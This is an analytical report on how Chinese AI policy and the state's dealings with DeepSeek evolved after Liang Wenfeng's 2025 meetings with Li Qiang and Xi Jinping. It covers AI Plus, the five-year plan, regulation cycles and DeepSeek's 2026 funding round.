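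The law does help AI companies get data. Du, an economist at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences who had noticed how well private AI companies were doing that year, pointed out that new AI systems need large amounts of good data, and that the law supports private firms in using data the government has opened to the public (Du, 2025). But other private firms may use the same data on the same terms, so AI companies are benefiting from a policy for private business in general.

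## What changed for AI and for DeepSeek afterwards?

Chinese leaders gave AI more public attention after the meetings, but they mostly asked for wider use of AI across the economy, as they had been doing before Liang met either Li or Xi. If Beijing gave frontier AI a new priority in early 2025, its later policies should have included more effort to build the most capable models.

### AI policy before 2025

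AI had been a national priority since 2017, when the government published a plan to make China a global leader in the field by 2030. According to Scott Singer and Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment (2025), provinces and cities then competed to offer subsidies and build research parks, and China's share of the world's equity funding for AI start-ups rose from 11% in 2016 to 48% in 2017. At the time, leaders thought of AI mainly as a set of applications, such as facial recognition, speech recognition and factory automation.

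In October 2018 the Politburo, the Party's top two dozen or so leaders, held a study session on AI. At these sessions an expert briefs the leaders on a subject and Xi gives his view of it. The session came shortly before Xi's symposium with private entrepreneurs on 1 November, so 2025 was not the first time he had turned to both AI and private business within a few months.

Li Qiang launched AI Plus, a programme for spreading AI through the economy, in the 2024 Government Work Report and promised to "step up R&D and application of big data and AI". He again urged people to apply AI when he visited Baidu and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on 13 March 2024, as Mo reported in *Premier calls for promotion of AI* (2024). Both organisations develop large models, and the visit came ten months before Li invited Liang.

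### Policy after the meetings

The draft that Li discussed with Liang and the other guests on 20 January became the *Report on the Work of the Government* of 5 March 2025 (Li, 2025). If Liang influenced any policy directly, it was probably through this report. In it, Li promised to support "the extensive application of large-scale AI models", which he had not mentioned in the AI passage of the previous year's report. He also wanted more AI phones, intelligent robots and connected electric cars, and he named embodied AI, which controls robots and other machines, as an industry of the future.

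The new wording slightly supports the priority reading, because DeepSeek makes large models. But Li promised to support the use of those models, and the 2025 passage drops the earlier promise of more AI research and development. Elsewhere in the report he called for research on "frontier and disruptive technologies" without naming AI. He also offered companies support to take on major national science projects, much as Xi had told officials to do in February, which fits the enlistment reading.

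Chen Changsheng, who helped lead the drafting group, explained the AI passage in similar terms. China Policy's *government work report reaffirms AI+ initiative* lists his priorities for 2025, starting with adoption by industry, farming and services, followed by smart devices and then large-scale trials in fields such as education and healthcare. Core technology and talent are fourth.

At the Politburo's second study session on AI, on 25 April 2025, Xi called for AI development to be oriented towards applications. He had said similar things in 2018, but ChinaTalk noted that the idea now appeared alongside self-reliance in the readout's title and opening summary. Xi also wanted China to master advanced chips and basic software, and he called AI's risks "unprecedented".

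Specialists disagreed about how much DeepSeek had changed. In DigiChina's *Forum* on the session, the researcher Kristy Loke argued that the company's success had not changed the government's strategy, which was still to expect breakthroughs from the market rather than give key resources to a few chosen companies to race towards artificial general intelligence (AGI). Helen Toner of Georgetown University pointed out that the readout does not mention large language models, reasoning models or AGI. Zheng Nanning, the expert who addressed the Politburo, had specialised in computer vision, which was not the booming field.

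Paul Triolo's view of the February guest list was also close to the priority reading. He saw Xi's call for chips and software as a direct response to American policy and concluded that it was "game on for AI supremacy". Johanna Costigan of the Paulson Institute thought policymakers tacitly supported AGI, as long as it was useful and reasonably safe. ChinaTalk found no particular emphasis on AGI, but thought Xi's plans for computing power and data sharing would also suit a push towards it.

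Loke and Toner's argument is more convincing. Xi's emphasis on applications shows that he cared more about putting AI to use than about training frontier models. His call for domestic chips is consistent with either priority, because China needs them both to run AI in factories and hospitals and to train frontier models.

AI Plus remained vague until that summer. Singer and Sheehan called it a "policy meme", a rallying cry that did not tell each ministry what to do. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued guidelines that set targets for the take-up of AI agents and new smart devices of more than 70% by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. They also call for better foundation models, but as one of several ways to support the use of AI in areas such as science, industry and government.

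The 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, follows the same approach. In its October 2025 proposals for the plan, the Party's Central Committee called for extending AI Plus to every industry. It also called for breakthroughs in the basic theory and core technology of AI, which is closer to frontier work. But AI was not on its list of technologies that deserved "extraordinary measures", which consisted of chips, machine tools, scientific instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing. If frontier AI had been the leadership's top priority, it would probably have been on the list. In January 2026, Li Qiang consulted Yan Junjie of MiniMax on a draft of the plan, so a model developer was again advising him on a policy that was mostly about other things.

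Xi gave AI much more public attention on 17 July 2026, when he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai, his first in-person appearance there. In the *Full text* of his speech (Xi, 2026), he makes four main points and doesn't mention large models or AGI in any of them. He encouraged open source, meaning the free release of software and models, and the use of AI in old and new industries. He also said AI must stay "always under human control". When he described China's progress, he mentioned AI Plus, smart devices in people's homes and intelligent manufacturing.

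Xi was partly addressing foreign governments and may not have wanted to talk to them about a race for the best model. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released its powerful Kimi K3 model at about the same time, and DigiChina's editors wrote in their *Forum* on the conference that the timing looked coordinated. If officials arranged it, they were at least happy to show off a frontier model.

### Did the meetings cause any of this?

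The meetings probably changed very little. The AI Plus programme was already ten months old when Liang met Li, and the guidelines of August 2025 set numerical targets for it. The work report is the most likely exception, because Liang was consulted on the draft and may have suggested the line about large models. But ChatGPT had been famous for two years by then, so the drafters would have known without him that such models mattered.

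The April study session was probably a response to DeepSeek, but not necessarily to either meeting. ChinaTalk cites a professor who needed more than three months to prepare for a session in 2013, and such lectures can have as many as three dress rehearsals. If this session took as long, organisers would have chosen its subject around January 2025, when Liang met Li and R1 became famous. DeepSeek's success may therefore explain both the session and Liang's invitations to the meetings. ChinaTalk also notes that study sessions usually set out policy that is already taking shape rather than introduce new policy.

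The meetings may have had more effect on lower-level officials. Local governments and state-owned companies hurried to use DeepSeek's models in early 2025, even though many were deep in debt. Singer and Sheehan attribute this partly to political incentives, since officials wanted to attract investment and look competent. Seeing Liang at Xi's symposium could have reassured them that DeepSeek was a safe choice. But the models were also good and free to use, which might have been reason enough to adopt them.

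### Does confidence bring control?

Singer and Sheehan argue that DeepSeek gave China's leaders new confidence in the country's AI, citing the invitations to AI pioneers as one sign. They expect this confidence to matter because, in their account, Beijing has loosened its rules when it felt behind in technology and the economy was weak, and tightened them when it felt strong.

They divide the years since 2017 into four periods:

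| Period | Technology and economy | What Beijing did |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | China was catching up, with growth of about 6.5% a year | Spent heavily and regulated little |
| 2020 to late 2022 | Chinese companies led in facial recognition, and growth reached 8.4% in 2021 | Cracked down on technology companies and wrote rules for algorithms |
| Late 2022 to early 2025 | ChatGPT showed that China was behind, and the economy slowed | Softened its draft rules on generative AI |
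| From early 2025 | DeepSeek restored confidence, but the economy stayed weak | Unclear, with some early signs of tighter control |

The third period supports their argument most clearly. In April 2023 the internet regulator proposed that AI developers guarantee that all their training data and output were true and accurate, which was practically impossible. Scholars and companies, including Baidu, objected, and the regulator published a milder version in July.

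Technological confidence and economic growth usually rose and fell together before 2025, so it is hard to tell which made the leaders tighten control. There are also only three earlier periods to compare, and the crackdown had other causes, such as Xi's campaign against inequality. Singer and Sheehan recognise that 2025 was different because confidence was rising while the economy remained weak, and they do not firmly predict another crackdown.

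Controls on AI seem to have tightened moderately since then. In March 2025 regulators adopted rules requiring labels on AI-generated content. After Xi's 2026 speech, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China told DigiChina that she expected more testing of models before release and stricter limits on what companies could publish. Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS, a German institute that studies China, mentioned media reports that Beijing might restrict access to Chinese open-source models. That would directly affect DeepSeek, which gives its models away. For the time being, though, Xi was still encouraging open source.

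### Scrutiny, contracts and money for DeepSeek

ChinaTalk had expected scrutiny, investment and government contracts to follow from official recognition, and MERICS warned that state capital comes with strings attached.

Singer and Sheehan cite press reports that authorities in Zhejiang were screening investors before they could meet DeepSeek's managers and had told headhunters to leave its staff alone. Some employees had reportedly handed in their passports because they had access to information that might count as state secrets. If these reports are right, they are better evidence for the priority reading than most of the official speeches, because a government is unlikely to guard researchers whose work it thinks unimportant. But the evidence is second-hand and not solid enough to rely on heavily.

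Government use of DeepSeek's models is easier to establish, though it probably earned the company little. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* reports that government bodies and companies connected R1 to their internal systems in 2025, and describes much of this as a fad. The models are free to run elsewhere, so DeepSeek earns money only when customers use them through its own servers.

State investment in DeepSeek came more than a year after the meetings and was smaller than early reports suggested. Liang had refused outside money for years. Fortune (2026) reported in May that the Chinese government was behind DeepSeek's first outside investment and named the Big Fund, a state fund for the chip industry, as lead investor. But when the round closed in June, Liang himself was the largest investor, as Jiang reported in *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry*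 (2026).

Sinocism (2026), translating a Chinese technology outlet, lists the main contributions to a round of more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion):

| Investor | Billion yuan |
|---|---|
| Liang Wenfeng | 20 |
| Tencent | 10 |
| CATL (batteries) | 5 |
| NetEase (games) | 3 |
| JD.com (online retail) | 3 |
| IDG Capital (venture capital) | 3 |
| National AI Industry Investment Fund | 1 |

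The last of these, a state fund, supplied about 2% of the money, which would buy roughly a quarter of 1% of the company at the reported valuation. Tencent put in ten times as much. This does not look like a government paying for a frontier AI champion, although officials may have thought DeepSeek could find the money elsewhere.

A small stake can still bring influence. During the crackdown, state bodies gained board seats at some technology companies. *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) does not mention a right to a board seat for the AI fund, and Jiang thought Liang's own investment was large enough to let him keep control of the company's direction. So there is little sign yet of the conditions that MERICS warned about.

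The state may gain more influence if DeepSeek sells shares to the public. *梁文锋与投资人4小时闭门会内容流出 AGI才是目标 不急着现在抢芝麻* (Lin, 2026) reports that the company was preparing for a 2027 listing on Shanghai's STAR Market, an exchange for technology companies. Chinese regulators would have to approve the listing, and officials quickly stopped one by a Jack Ma company in 2020.

DeepSeek had also started a second funding round, hoping to raise at least 10 billion yuan. It suspended the round in July 2026, partly because Liang was frustrated that his remarks at an investor meeting had leaked, according to people who spoke to Fan and Li. Their account does not suggest that the government was involved.

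### Liang's leaked remarks about the state

The leaked remarks come from the unconfirmed minutes that Yicai quoted, which record an online meeting held in May 2026, during the first round. Bloomberg did not verify them, but *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？* (Li Lei and Wen Menghua, 2026) reports that an investor in DeepSeek told a Chinese newspaper the content was genuine. The minutes are therefore probably close to what Liang said, though the translations may be inexact.

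In the version translated by The Low Down, a business newsletter, Liang was asked whether DeepSeek was modelled on an organisation such as Bell Labs, the American telephone company's research laboratory. He told investors that DeepSeek, unlike Bell Labs, had to earn its living, and that "the government won't give me a single cent". ChinaTalk took him to mean that the state would not rescue the company if it failed, but warned against taking this literally, since he wanted to convince investors that he would be careful with money. The state AI fund invested in the same round, but Liang may have been talking about subsidies rather than money given in exchange for a share of the company.

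Liang also complained that China had far too many companies building foundation models. He said the United States had perhaps three and could concentrate its resources on them, while China spread its own thinly. He made this complaint more than a year after the two meetings, and it matches Loke's view that Beijing had not chosen a few companies to back. It is evidence against the priority reading from someone who would have benefited if that reading were right. But Liang also had an interest in saying it, because DeepSeek would probably survive if the industry shrank.

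Liang's remarks about chips fit the enlistment reading better. According to ChinaTalk, Huawei had allocated DeepSeek 16,000 of its Ascend 950 AI chips, fewer than it sold to larger internet companies. Liang said those companies needed the chips more than DeepSeek, and he was buying them mainly to support a Chinese hardware industry. ChinaTalk concluded that he did not want DeepSeek to be an arm of the state but saw value in working with Beijing on technological independence. Xi had asked private companies for similar help in February 2025, although Liang also had a commercial reason to want a Chinese alternative to American chips.
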